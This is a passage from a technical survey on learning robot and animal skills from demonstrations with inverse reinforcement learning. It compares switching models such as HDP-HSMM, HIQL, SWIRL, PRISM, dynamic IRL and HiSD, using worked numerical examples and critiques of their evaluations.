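A first check is to compute the likelihood of recordings left out of the fitting. The forward pass described earlier does this by adding up the probabilities of all possible labellings. In a BP-HMM, the analyst must also average over the skill lists and transition rows that the new recording might have. A skill that fits only the noise in one recording will not raise the likelihood of others. But splitting a skill into exact copies leaves the likelihood unchanged, so this check cannot detect duplicate skills.

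When the true labels are available, a matched label error penalises splitting one true skill into several inferred copies. It pairs each true skill with at most one inferred skill, choosing the pairs that agree most, and counts all other time steps as errors. Suppose three inferred skills cover 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time a driver spends hitting cars. Labelling each inferred skill with the true skill it overlaps most gives no error over that time. Matching gives an error of 50 per cent, because only the largest of the three is paired with hitting cars.

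Agreement between runs can be measured without true labels, so this check also works for human demonstrators. With ten runs, the adjusted Rand index can measure how similar the segmentations are in each of the 45 pairs. Low agreement means that a single run is unreliable. High agreement is less conclusive because all the runs can contain the same error, as they probably did with the extra stop at the coffee in the drinks experiment.

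To look for copies directly, an analyst can compare policies. Comparing weights would not work, since R and R′ in the three-place example have nothing in common except the behaviour they produce. One simple procedure has four steps:

1. Take the recorded states from both skills.
2. Compute the action probabilities under each reward in all of those states.
3. If the average difference is small, fit one reward to the combined data.
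4. Keep the merged skill unless the separate rewards predict new recordings clearly better.

This is similar to the count for which Gassiat and Rousseau proved consistency. *Automatic Identification of Driving Maneuver Patterns using a Robust Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2023) goes further and merges redundant states during inference, but its driving model has no rewards.

It is hard to decide how small the difference between two fitted skills must be to merge them. In the simplest case that Gassiat and Rousseau analyse, with one true state and two fitted ones, the copies' parameters approach the true value at a rate of n^(−1/4). Halving the gap therefore takes about 16 times as much data, so copies of one skill can look different even in long recordings. A very strict tolerance would leave such copies separate, while a loose one could merge two aims that happen to lead to similar actions.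 No tolerance can separate two aims that differ only in situations that never arose in the demonstrations.

Some cases also depend on what the analyst wants to call a skill, such as the separate skills for moving to the coffee with an open and a closed hand. The arm may move similarly in both, but a robot that approaches with a closed hand can't pick anything up, and one that opens its hand while returning the coffee will drop it. Merging the two would bring the count closer to Ranchod's but make the skill less useful for making coffee.

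## What if the moment of switching depends on the situation or the past?

In the sticky HDP-HMM and the BP-HMM, the probability of leaving a skill is the same at every time step, regardless of how long the skill has lasted, where the demonstrator is, or what happened before the skill began. Under this assumption, someone fetching coffee would be as likely to give up halfway as to stop on reaching it. People don't behave like this, and several other models relax the assumption in different ways.

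### How long does a skill last?

If a skill continues with probability 0.95 at each step, its segments last 20 steps on average. But the most likely length is one step, and the standard deviation is 19.5 steps. About 23 per cent of segments last five steps or fewer, and nearly 5 per cent last more than 60. A segment that has lasted 100 steps will still last another 20 on average.

Carrying a container from its usual place to the pot takes a much more regular amount of time than this. An HMM can imitate regular lengths by chaining several copies of a skill. Four copies that each last five steps on average still give a mean of 20 steps, but the standard deviation falls to 8.9. Splitting a skill can therefore improve the model's fit even if the skill's reward is exactly right. Johnson and Willsky (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, warn that data like these can lead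 to unnecessary states and unrealistically rapid switching. This can't explain the extra skills in Ranchod's driving and boat tests, where the aims changed at random, but it could add to over-splitting when the demonstrator is human.

Johnson and Willsky's own model, the HDP-HSMM, draws the length of each segment once instead of deciding at every step whether to stay. (The S stands for "semi".) It generates a recording as follows:

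1. Choose the next skill k from the current skill's row of transition probabilities, leaving out the current skill j itself. The probability of k becomes πⱼₖ/(1 − πⱼⱼ).
2. Draw a duration from skill k's own distribution of durations.
3. Stay in skill k for that many steps, then return to the first step.

The rows still share common weights β, so the number of skills is not fixed in advance. The first step excludes the current skill because drawing the same skill twice, for ten steps each time, would produce a single segment of 20 steps, and the duration distribution would no longer describe the segments. Each skill also has its own duration parameters, so closing the gripper can be short and carrying the coffee can be long. The sticky HDP-HMM uses the same κ for both skills.

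Durations can help locate a boundary when the actions don't determine it. The walker who went north, east and then south was equally likely to have switched skills at step 5, 6, 7 or 8, because the steps east are consistent with either skill. Suppose earlier recordings suggest that the first skill's duration has a Poisson distribution with a mean of four steps, and that the second skill usually lasts much longer. The four probabilities then become 0.38, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12.

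Drawing the labels takes more computation because the computer must consider every possible length for a segment starting at each step. A recording with 500 steps and eight skills needs about 2 million operations, compared with 32,000 for an ordinary HMM. Limiting segments to 60 steps reduces this to about 270,000. Johnson and Willsky report that their samplers need far fewer iterations, which offsets the extra computation. In a reward-based model, the difference would hardly matter because planning takes most of the computing time.

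They tested the model on simulated data and on separating a home's power use into individual appliances. A shorter paper, *The Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Semi-Markov Model* (Johnson, 2012), adds tests on speaker recordings and Morse code. None of these tests involved rewards. *Infinite Structured Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2014) describes a related model that can also restrict which skills may follow which. One option is a left-to-right order, in which no skill returns after it has ended. That would be too strict for the drinks example, because the operator pours two or three times.

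Explicit durations can also make segmentation worse when the situation changes. Suppose reaching for the coffee usually takes 12 commands, and someone moves the coffee so that it takes 24. Under a Poisson distribution with mean 12, a segment of 24 steps is about 145 times less probable than one of 12. Under a geometric distribution with the same mean, it is only 2.8 times less probable. The model with more realistic durations therefore penalizes the long segment more, which favors cutting the reach in two. A wider distribution would reduce the problem, but it would not capture how the duration of a reach depends on the distance to the coffee.

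### Stopping when the object is reached

A more direct solution is to make the switching probability depend on the state. Suppose reaching for the coffee ends with probability 0.9 once the hand reaches it and with probability 0.001 at any earlier step. Before we look at the actions, a boundary on arrival is about 900 times as probable as one a step earlier. In a Markov chain where both skills have the same staying probability, the two boundaries would be equally probable.

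Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, make the next skill depend on the current skill and the current state. In the simplest version, every state the demonstrator visited has its own table of switching probabilities. With eight skills, each table has 56 free probabilities, and the drinks robot seldom visits the same state twice.

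Their other version uses features of the situation, such as whether there is a barrier. If x(s) lists the features observed in state s, the probability of moving from skill j to skill k is

p(k | j, s) = exp(ωⱼₖ · x(s)) / (1 + Σₗ exp(ωⱼₗ · x(s))),

where the ω are weights that the algorithm learns. The sum leaves out one reference skill, whose probability is 1 divided by the same denominator.

In one simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, an expert crosses a five-by-five grid and may turn back at a barrier. The score for continuing towards the destination is the sum of a constant of 12 and a weight of −11 if there is a barrier, so it is 1 at a barrier and 12 elsewhere. The probability of turning back is therefore 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, at a barrier and about 1 in 163,000 elsewhere. When they removed every demonstration that passed through one barrier square, the algorithm still estimated the switching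 probabilities there accurately, because it had learned about barriers from the other squares.

Nguyen and colleagues also used recordings from 59 taxis in Singapore that had the same origin and destination, and let switching depend on the taxi's speed. The algorithm found one reward for driving directly to the destination and another for detouring along certain roads. Drivers on the direct route rarely switched, while those on a detour tended to stay on it at low speed and abandon it at high speed. Speed isn't necessarily the cause, though. In the example they describe, the taxi was slow because it was climbing a slip road, so its speed partly indicated where it was.

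All three tests compared the new model only with the clustering method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, which doesn't allow switching within a demonstration. The new model gave the demonstrations a higher likelihood each time. That is good evidence for switching, but only a comparison with a model whose switching probabilities are constant could show whether they need to depend on the state.

### Subgoals assigned by place or time

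A model can also drop the transition probabilities altogether. Michini and How's clustering rule does this, but it ignores where and when each step took place. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) keeps the subgoals but makes steps that are close in space or time likely to share one.

Their prior links each item to another item or to itself, and links to nearby items are more likely. Items connected directly or through others form a group with a single subgoal. The number of groups can grow with the data. The two versions differ in what the items are.

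In the time-based version, called ddBNIRL-T, the items are the recorded time steps. Suppose the weight of a link between two steps is exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the number of steps between them. A link to the next step is then about 90 times as probable as a link to a step ten away. In an earlier example, an ambiguous step in the middle of subgoal A was assigned to subgoal B with probability 0.6 because B was more common overall. If the ten steps on either side all belong to A, the probability that the ambiguous step links to a step of B falls below 1 per cent. So the time-based version favours long segments without a transition matrix, but it doesn't learn which subgoal tends to follow which.

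In the place-based version, ddBNIRL-S, the items are the states. The distance from one state to another is the average number of steps the best policy needs to get there, so two squares on opposite sides of a wall can be far apart. This version can predict what the demonstrator would do in a state that no recording contains, because that state still has distances to all the others. Adding a constant to the link weights makes it easier for distant regions to share a subgoal. Šošić and colleagues developed the approach from *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (2016), which divides the states in a similar way but learns policies without rewards.

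The place-based version gives each state exactly one subgoal, so it fails over the pot, where the drinks operator did different things in the same state. Šošić and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend the place-based version for demonstrators whose aims are constant, and the time-based version if the aims change or depend on something the state leaves out.

They also change the softmax policy. With the usual one, a walker who heads up the middle of a grid seems quite likely to be aiming for a top corner. An agent that bumps into the walls of a corner tends to stay there and keeps collecting the reward, which inflates the Q-values. Šošić and colleagues therefore rescale the values in each state,

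Q•(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − minₐ′ Q(s, a′)] / [maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − minₐ′ Q(s, a′)],

before they apply the softmax. The best action then always has a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, whatever the size of the reward. The disadvantage is that a choice that hardly matters looks as decisive as one that matters a great deal. Values of 9.00 and 8.99 become 1 and 0, and so do values of 9 and 1.

Šošić and colleagues report better results than the original subgoal model on every task they tried, including tasks where the expert's true reward was not a set of subgoals. Those results reflect both the new prior and the rescaled values.

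### What the current state leaves out

Predicting where the drinks operator will return a container after pouring requires information about where the container came from. The current skill and state are not enough, because before each of the eighteen returns the arm is in the same position over the pot and has just finished the same skill. A model with state-dependent switching can therefore learn only how often the arm goes to each place next.

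A Markov chain can keep track of which container is in the hand by using different skills for pouring sugar, coffee and cocoa, even if all three have the same reward. It would also need a separate skill for carrying each container to the pot and another for bringing it upright. With a single transition matrix, knowing which container is in the hand would make the eighteen returns together up to 240 million times as probable, before any penalty for the six extra skills. So an over-split library may mean that the demonstrator's switching depends on the past. NPBRS didn't split pouring in this way in the drinks experiment, so its transition probabilities could not represent which container had to go back.

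A method can sometimes find good segments without modeling such dependence. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) use an ordinary Markov chain over a fixed number of skills in their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL). HIQL alternates between using forward and backward passes to compute each skill's probability at every step and refitting each skill's reward to the steps weighted by those probabilities.

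HIQL fits the rewards without a long search. If we set the softmax scale to 1, then for any two actions a and b in the same state,

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s).

The observed action probabilities therefore determine the differences between the Q-values. Subtracting the discounted value of what comes next leaves the differences between the immediate rewards, which are the solution to linear equations. These equations don't determine the average reward in each state, so the solver has to set it. This is another case of the ambiguity in IRL that normalisation removes.

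Zhu and colleagues tested HIQL on an expert whose switches depended on place and time, and didn't follow a Markov chain. The expert crossed a five-by-five grid and had a 30 per cent chance of changing its goal at each barrier. If it was still going at the eighth step, it also had a 50 per cent chance of giving up and heading home. Even so, HIQL's predictions were almost as good as the expert's policy allowed. The two goals were in opposite corners, so the expert's movements would soon have shown which one it was pursuing, whatever the model assumed about switching.

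*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIRL, a model in which the next skill depends on the current skill and state, as it does in the model of Nguyen and colleagues. In SWIRL, the rewards and policies can also depend on the last L states. Ke and colleagues treat both HIQL and the model of Nguyen and colleagues as special cases of SWIRL.

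They use a mouse as an example. After drinking at a water port, a mouse that is still nearby will probably look for something else to do. A mouse far from the port has probably been away for a while and may be thirsty again. The mouse's location therefore roughly indicates how long ago it drank. But location would be misleading for a mouse that falls asleep next to the port, because the switching probabilities don't include the time since its last drink.

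The window of past states doesn't help much with the drinks either. It affects what the demonstrator does within a skill but not the choice of the next skill. It also has to be short, because SWIRL treats every possible sequence of L states as a separate state. A maze with 127 locations has 16,129 such sequences for L = 2 and about 2 million for L = 3. To show where a container came from, the window would have to cover the whole pouring, probably dozens of commands. Still, Ke and colleagues found that SWIRL did better than versions without history on a simulated data set and two sets of animal recordings, so even a short memory can be useful.

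(A robot-learning method by Krishnan and colleagues is also called SWIRL. According to *Show me what you want* (2023), it learned tasks such as parallel parking and surgical cutting. Šošić and colleagues explain that it locates the switches from local changes in the motion and does its inference in several separate stages. It has no direct connection with the model of Ke and colleagues.)

### A recurrent network that sets the skill probabilities

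PRISM, a model by Sheng and colleagues, replaces the transition matrix with a recurrent neural network. At each step of the recording, the network updates a 128-number summary of the steps so far and outputs a probability fₜ(k) for every skill k. After training, the summary could in principle record how many barriers the demonstrator has met or which container they are holding, without anyone choosing a window length.

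PRISM then combines these probabilities with the softmax policies. The probability that skill k was in force at step t is

wₜ(k) = fₜ(k) π(aₜ | sₜ, k) / Σⱼ fₜ(j) π(aₜ | sₜ, j).

As in HIQL, these probabilities serve as weights when the algorithm refits the rewards. It also trains the network to predict them.

Once the network has produced its output, the formula treats each step separately. This makes the calculation fast, but later steps can't inform the label of an earlier one. For the walker's last step east, the later steps south reduced the first skill's probability from 0.79 to 0.26. A recurrent network that reads from the beginning hasn't reached those steps when it labels the last step east. It can only compensate if it has learned from similar recordings when the switch usually comes.

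Nothing in the formula discourages rapid switching, so Sheng and colleagues can add two penalties for changes in the network's output from one step to the next. They point out that these penalties are not a prior over sequences of skills. The penalties only influence how the network trains and, unlike a sticky prior, imply no particular segment length before there are data. Sheng and colleagues also tried a version with a real transition prior, which predicted about as well but produced rewards that were harder to interpret.

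| Model | What determines the next skill | What the reward depends on | Number of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDP-HSMM | the current skill, once its duration has run out | (no rewards) | open |
| Nguyen, Low and Jaillet's model | the current skill, the state and features observed there | the state | fixed |
| ddBNIRL | nearness in place or time | a target state | open |
| HIQL | the current skill | the state and action | fixed |
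| SWIRL | the current skill and the state | the last L states and the action | fixed |
| PRISM | all the states and actions so far | the state and action | fixed |

Every model in the table that combines full reward functions with a learned switching rule requires the user to set the number of skills. Zhu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets researchers choose how finely to divide the behaviour. That makes sense for a biologist who wants to compare two or three known drives, but it is less helpful for someone who doesn't know what skills a set of robot demonstrations contains.

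### How well does PRISM work?

Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a grid where the expert gets frustrated. A hidden counter c goes up by one at each barrier and returns to zero after the expert switches aims. The probability of a switch is min(0.15c, 0.9). If the expert can switch only at barriers, the probability is 0.15 at the first barrier and 0.75 at the fifth, and a switch comes after 2.9 barriers on average. A model whose switching probability depends on being at a barrier, but not on how many came before, would have to use about 0.34 every time, which is too high at first and too low later.

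PRISM had the highest likelihood on new demonstrations, but HIQL came close, although its switching probabilities depend on neither the barriers nor the counter. PRISM's recovered rewards were only slightly better than HIQL's. The average error in the values was 5.60 with PRISM and 6.12 with HIQL for the aim of giving up and going home, and 2.40 and 2.51 for the aim of reaching the goal. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both aims, but their table lists an error of 2.06 for the goal when they fitted a single reward to everything. They also didn't include a model whose switches depend on the current state, so we can't separate the benefit of recognising a barrier from the benefit of remembering earlier ones.

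The second test used recordings of ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. A mouse could get water at one end point, but at most once every 90 seconds, so the time since its last drink mattered. With three skills, PRISM had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on new recordings, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with L = 2. If these are averages per action, PRISM gave the mice's actions a typical probability of 52 per cent, and SWIRL gave them 48 per cent. The three skills correspond to looking for water, going home and exploring.

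It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from better memory, because PRISM's network takes the current action as input, along with the current state, when it computes the skill probabilities. Suppose a walker tosses a fair coin at every step to decide between north and east, and a model has one skill that goes north with probability 0.9 and another that goes east with probability 0.9. No method can predict the tosses with an average log-likelihood above −0.69. But a network that is given the action can select the matching skill every time and score −0.11.

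Sheng and colleagues don't define their test log-likelihood, so it is unclear whether it includes this advantage. If it does, the comparison with SWIRL is unfair, and adding skills would tend to raise the score even if those skills were unrelated to the demonstrator's aims. The same design would be a problem for a robot, which needs to know the current skill before it can choose an action.

The maze results also don't establish how many skills the mice had. Sheng and colleagues say that the improvement levels off from four skills onward, but in their table the log-likelihood continues to rise, from −0.59 with four skills to −0.55 with five and −0.52 with six. They chose three skills partly because the task has two obvious aims, water and home, and partly to match the main results for SWIRL.

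For the third test, they used BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. PRISM needs a finite list of states, so they passed each camera image through a pretrained vision network and sorted the results into 2,048 groups. They similarly sorted the arm's movements into 32 actions. The log-likelihood rose from −2.52 with one skill to −1.17 with four and −0.82 with six. They interpreted the four skills as approaching or departing, grasping, carrying, and being idle.

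Sheng and colleagues set both smoothness penalties to zero here, so the segments stayed together without explicit encouragement. But they judged the segments by looking at the images and did not score them against human labels. The states were also very coarse. A typical demonstration visited only about eight of the 2,048 states, so one state often covered several steps in which the arm kept moving.

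PRISM's combined skill for approaching and departing is a warning sign. Moving towards an object and moving away from it usually have different aims, so a model that infers rewards should tend to separate them. PRISM seems instead to have grouped the steps by the kind of movement, much as the BP-AR-HMM put reaching for the marker and drawing the X into one skill.

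## What if the demonstrator blends goals or plans ahead?

SWIRL and PRISM relax the rules about when a demonstrator switches skills, but like the earlier models they assume that exactly one skill, with one reward function, produced each action. This assumption is doubtful when someone carrying a full cup across a room tries to be quick without spilling.

Suppose this person can walk fast, at a moderate pace or slowly. The first two rows of the table give the long-run value of each pace for each aim. The other rows give the softmax probabilities with a scale of 1.

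| | Fast | Moderate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for speed | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Value for not spilling | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability, speed only | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Probability, not spilling only | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Probability, both aims added | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

A demonstrator who alternated between the two aims would choose the moderate pace 26 per cent of the time, regardless of how long they spent on each, compared with 58 per cent for one who pursued both at once. A switching model can represent this compromise by giving one skill a reward that includes both aims, or by adding a constraint against tilting the cup. Either works as long as the balance between the aims stays the same.

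If the balance shifts gradually, a switching model has to approximate the change with a series of jumps. Suppose a waiter becomes more hurried over 1,000 time steps, and the value of a careful movement relative to a quick one falls steadily from 2 to −2. The probability of a careful movement then falls from 0.88 to 0.12. A model with two skills would set this probability to about 0.72 for the first half and 0.28 for the second, with a boundary in the middle even though nothing distinctive happened there. Using four skills instead would raise the log likelihood by about 23 on average, making the actions more than ten billion times as probable. With a staying probability of 0.92, the two extra switches would reduce the prior probability of the skill sequence by a factor of only 132. More recordings of the waiter would strengthen the evidence for skills that he doesn't have, so this problem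 needs a different model.

### Goal maps with changing weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the balance itself change over time. Their method, dynamic IRL, uses a small number of goal maps, each of which assigns a reward to every place. The reward at time t is a weighted sum of the maps,

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s),

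where uₖ is a goal map and αₖ,ₜ is its weight at that time. For a mouse in a maze, one map might reward only the water port and another only the mouse's home. Both weights can be high at once.

Each weight follows a random walk:

αₖ,ₜ = αₖ,ₜ₋₁ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²).

In one simulation σ was about 0.09. With that value, moving a weight by 1 in a single step multiplies the prior density by e⁻⁶⁴ compared with no change, while spreading the same move evenly over ten steps multiplies it by only e⁻⁶·⁴. The prior therefore tends to make an abrupt switch look gradual in the inferred weights unless the data strongly support the jump.

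Dynamic IRL computes Q-values from rₜ and chooses actions with a softmax policy. It needs no separate softmax scale because larger weights already make the choices more deterministic. The fitting algorithm alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights, holding the other fixed each time.

With two maps, a five-by-five grid and 50 time steps, the algorithm estimates 150 numbers, whereas a separate reward for every place at every time would require 1,250. Ashwood and her co-authors generated 200 demonstrations on such a grid and fitted the model to 160 of them. The recovered maps and weights closely matched the true ones, apart from differences that don't affect behaviour, such as a constant added to every reward.

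The method assumes that all demonstrations have the same weights at any given time, and the simulated ones did. This is a strong requirement for real recordings. Ke and colleagues object that the trajectories must be highly similar or already clustered. Ashwood and colleagues say that they need more than a hundred trajectories.

### Do thirsty mice blend their goals?

The recordings of real animals are the maze data described in the previous section, from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021). The mice spent 90 per cent of their time in the maze exploring, and they had to make six correct turns to reach the water.

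Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select similar trips that began at the mouse's home, 200 from thirsty mice and 207 from mice with free access to water outside the maze. For the thirsty mice, dynamic IRL found a water map and a home map. The reward for water was higher at first, but the reward for home overtook it after about six seconds. For the mice with free access to water, dynamic IRL found a home map and an "explore" map, which gave home a low reward and many other places a high one. In both groups, dynamic IRL predicted new trips much better than IRL with a fixed reward.

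This is good evidence that the mice's aims changed during a trip, but not that they changed gradually. Suppose every mouse switches abruptly from seeking water to heading home once it has drunk, some after four seconds and others after eight. Dynamic IRL has only one set of weights for each second, so it would show a gradual change in the average. The crossover at six seconds may only mark when a typical mouse had reached the water.

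Individual trips could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that halfway through the change, a mouse comes to two junctions in a row where one branch leads towards water and the other towards home. If every mouse gives both aims equal weight, its two choices match half the time. If half the mice want only water and half only home, and each follows its aim with probability 0.9, the two choices match 82 per cent of the time.

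Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL, which allows only abrupt switches, to the same two sets of trips. It predicted held-out trips better than dynamic IRL in both sets, and with two or more skills it also did better on the Bayesian information criterion. The probability of the water-seeking skill, averaged over the thirsty mice's trips, still fell gradually, as it would if different mice switched at different times. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function may describe the mice's changes of goal better than a smooth curve.

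But switching doesn't explain all of HIQL's advantage. On the simulated grid, it predicted better than dynamic IRL even when both methods used a single, unchanging reward. Zhu and colleagues think this is probably because HIQL computes rewards by solving linear equations. Its rewards can also depend on the action, while those of dynamic IRL depend only on the place. With two aims, dynamic IRL at its best setting recovered the values for reaching the goal more accurately than HIQL, with an error of 2.97 compared with 5.58, but it did poorly on the aim of giving up. The test also favoured HIQL because the simulated expert switched abruptly.

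Two of the three developers of dynamic IRL have since moved to discrete switching. In *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024) write that the weights in the earlier study switched discretely, even though the model treated them as continuous. Their new model has a sticky Markov chain over skills, each with its own reward map. It has few enough parameters that it can be fit to each mouse separately.

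The data averaged 15,000 time steps for each of the ten thirsty mice, compared with about 4,000 decisions in the earlier analysis of selected trips. Three maps were typically enough. Every mouse had a water-seeking map, which it used 30 to 40 per cent of the time, and the other maps represented exploration of different parts of the maze. Five mice used all three maps about equally, and the other five hardly used the third.

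These results are easier to interpret because they don't average over animals. However, Jha and colleagues did not compare their model's predictions with those of dynamic IRL, and a sticky Markov chain will divide any recording into discrete segments, including the waiter's. Sheng and colleagues also consider gradual change inconsistent with evidence that animals use discrete strategies, but they did not test dynamic IRL on the maze data. Fitting models of gradual change and switching, with the same form of reward, to long recordings of single animals could settle the dispute. So far, the evidence favours switching for these mice, but we can infer little from it about a person with a full cup, whose aims all apply to the same movement.

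### Preparing for the next step

Dynamic IRL computes the Q-values at each moment as if the current weights would last forever. The switching models discussed so far usually treat the current skill the same way. Jha and colleagues consider this biologically plausible because an animal presumably plans according to its current internal state. But a person who knows what comes next may plan for that too.

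Suppose a cook has to pick up a long tray by the handle at either end and carry it to the oven. The near handle is 4 steps away and leaves 7 steps to the oven. The far handle is 6 steps away but leaves only 3. Let the value of each option be minus the number of steps remaining, with a softmax scale of 1.

| What the model includes | Steps via the near end | Steps via the far end | Probability of the detour |
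|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the tray | 4 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Reaching the tray and then the oven | 11 | 9 | 0.88 |

A model that sees only the first subgoal treats a sensible choice as a probable mistake. (If the tray had only one handle, the rest of the task would be the same whichever way the cook reached it, and foresight would make no difference.)

A segmenter could explain the detour by adding a skill for reaching the far end. To see how strong the evidence for that skill would be, suppose the cook can go on or turn back at every step. Under "reach the tray", the first step towards the far end has a probability of 0.12. Both ends are then equally close, so the second step has a probability of 0.5. The remaining four have a probability of 0.88 each, which gives the whole walk a probability of about 0.036. Under "reach the far end", all six steps have a probability of 0.88 each, and the whole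 walk has a probability of 0.47.

The extra skill makes the detour 13 times as probable. It can replace "reach the tray" in that recording, so it doesn't require an extra switch. With three recordings of the detour, the factor in favour of the extra skill is about 2,200. Each further recording of the detour multiplies this by 13, so more recordings in the same kitchen strengthen the mistake.

A single skill with a full reward function could also fit the detour. If the reward for reaching the far end were 4 higher than for the near end, the probability of the detour would again be 0.88. But that reward would combine the cook's interest in the tray with the position of the oven. If someone moved the oven to the other end of the kitchen, a robot with this reward would still prefer the far end of the tray.

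Recordings with the oven in several places would reveal the pattern to an analyst. To represent its cause, though, the model has to include the value of the next skill. One way to do this is to compute

Q_z(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R_z(s′) + γ Σ_z′ p(z′ | z, s′) V_z′(s′)],

where V_z′(s′) is the value of being in s′ with skill z′ in force. The second sum averages over staying in the current skill and switching to each of the others. The switching probabilities also have to depend on the state, so that the model expects the cook to head for the oven after picking up the tray. The disadvantage is that the rewards no longer separate into one problem per skill, as they do in HIQL and PRISM. Changing the reward for reaching the oven also changes the value of each end of the tray.

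### Skills inside skills

Making a mocha involves adding sugar, which in turn involves fetching the sugar, pouring it and putting it back. A flat sequence of labels can represent only one of these levels at a time, so a time step labelled "pour" can't also belong to "add sugar" and "make a mocha". A stickier prior may favour longer skills, but it doesn't nest shorter skills within them.

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) adds the higher levels after segmentation. Its method, HiSD, first matches the images or other features in each recording to a set of skills, with a penalty for giving nearby time steps different labels. The user has to set the maximum number of skills. HiSD then replaces each segment, whatever its length, with a single symbol and looks for repeated sequences of symbols. It doesn't use actions or infer rewards.

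The Sequitur algorithm does this by building a grammar, a set of rules in which one symbol stands for a sequence of others. No pair of neighbouring symbols may occur more than once in the grammar, so a repeated pair becomes a new rule. Every rule must also be used at least twice. HiSD puts a marker between recordings and does not let any rule include it.

The drinks show how this works. Let C, K and S stand for moving to the coffee, cocoa and sugar, P for moving to the pot and T for pouring. Without the gripper skills, coffee with sugar is CPTPCSPTPS and hot chocolate is KPTPKSPTPS. Sequitur reduces them to

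- coffee with sugar = C B C A
- hot chocolate = K B K A
- A = S B S
- B = P T P

Here B is "pour over the pot" and A is "add sugar", which contains B. There is no rule for adding coffee because only one of the two recordings includes it. Another recording that includes adding coffee would supply the missing repetition, so more data can help with this part of the problem.

Segmentation errors are harder to handle. In the drinks experiment, NPBRS inserted a false stop at the coffee between the cocoa and the sugar, which would change the second recording to KPTPKCSPTPS. Both recordings would then contain CSPTPS, and Sequitur would make that whole string one unit, so "add sugar" would no longer be a separate unit. The merged unit would begin with putting the coffee back in one recording and with the false stop in the other.

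Harvey and colleagues tested HiSD on Craftax, a two-dimensional game about gathering resources and making tools, and on Minecraft. They compared it with two earlier methods, OMPN and CompILE, which also received the recorded actions and the true order of the subtasks. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much the inferred segments overlap the true ones. The last two columns give the number of different hierarchies, or trees, among about 500 recordings.

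| Task | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE | Trees from true labels | Trees from HiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather wood and stone | 63 | 75 | 76 | 9 | 9 |
| Stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66 | 30 | 45 | 1 | 36 |
| Stone pickaxe, varied order | 59 | 27 | 32 | 7 | 47 |
| Mixed goals | 62 | 49 | 56 | 5 | 13 |
| Minecraft, 14 skills | 38 | 14 | 6 | 151 | 500 |
| Minecraft, 44 skills | 31 | 14 | 6 | 293 | 500 |

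HiSD did worse than both alternatives on the simplest task and better on the others, although its lead over CompILE on the mixed goals was within the margin of error. In Minecraft, every recording had its own tree, so the method found no consistent way to divide the whole task.

The trees in the "true labels" column come from running Sequitur on correct segments. They show how much segmentation errors matter, but not whether the grammar matches the way a person would divide the task. For the stone pickaxe in a fixed order, the tree from the true labels is a single unit with seven parts and no levels in between, because Sequitur does not group any part of a sequence separately when every recording is the same. HiSD's trees for this task were twice as deep on average, and the extra depth came from segmentation errors.

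The nested units can still be useful. Harvey and colleagues trained agents to make a wooden pickaxe, which is one stage of making a stone pickaxe. Agents that could choose whole units did better than agents with only the separate skills. In a Minecraft task of collecting a log, agents with HiSD's units succeeded half the time, while agents with units from the true labels succeeded every time.

More recordings won't remove the effect of segmentation errors, because each recording adds errors of its own. If a task has 12 segments and each is right with probability 0.95, only about 54 per cent of recordings will have every segment right. Harvey and colleagues suggest replacing Sequitur with a probabilistic grammar, which could weigh several readings of a noisy sequence. They also acknowledge that HiSD, like the switching models, allows only one skill at a time, which is a problem for a robot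 that moves and grasps at the same time.

A probabilistic grammar would have more effect if it were part of the segmentation model. HiSD builds its grammar only after the labels are final, so finding "add sugar" in many recordings can't help it remove a false stop from another recording.

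## Can the recovered skills be reused on new tasks?

A skill library is most useful if a robot can apply it to tasks that nobody has demonstrated. Reuse is also the main argument for storing each skill as a reward. A policy records what to do in each state, but a robot can optimise a reward again to get a new policy when the room, the task or its own body changes. Ranchod argues that robots with different abilities need different policies but can have the same goals. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) give the example of a two-finger gripper's policy, which is nearly impossible to transfer directly to a three-finger gripper because the commands don't match. A reward for approaching, grasping and moving an object may suit both.

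A robot can handle some changes to a task without a recovered reward. If someone moves the coffee 20 cm to the left, a policy that defines movements relative to the coffee still works, while one based on joint angles sends the arm to the old spot. Niekum and colleagues relied on this when their robot filled in the survey in new layouts. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) describes a recent version in which an AI agent divides the demonstrations into skills, and each skill gets its own policy based on motion relative to objects. Rewards therefore matter mostly for changes that call for different movements, such as an obstacle in the way, a slippery floor or a different hand.

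### What a reward needs in a new setting

Suppose a robot can reach its goal in two steps along a ledge or in four steps by a safer route. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 2 as in the swamp example. The ledge route has a value of 9 and the safer route 7.29, so a demonstrator takes the ledge 97 per cent of the time.

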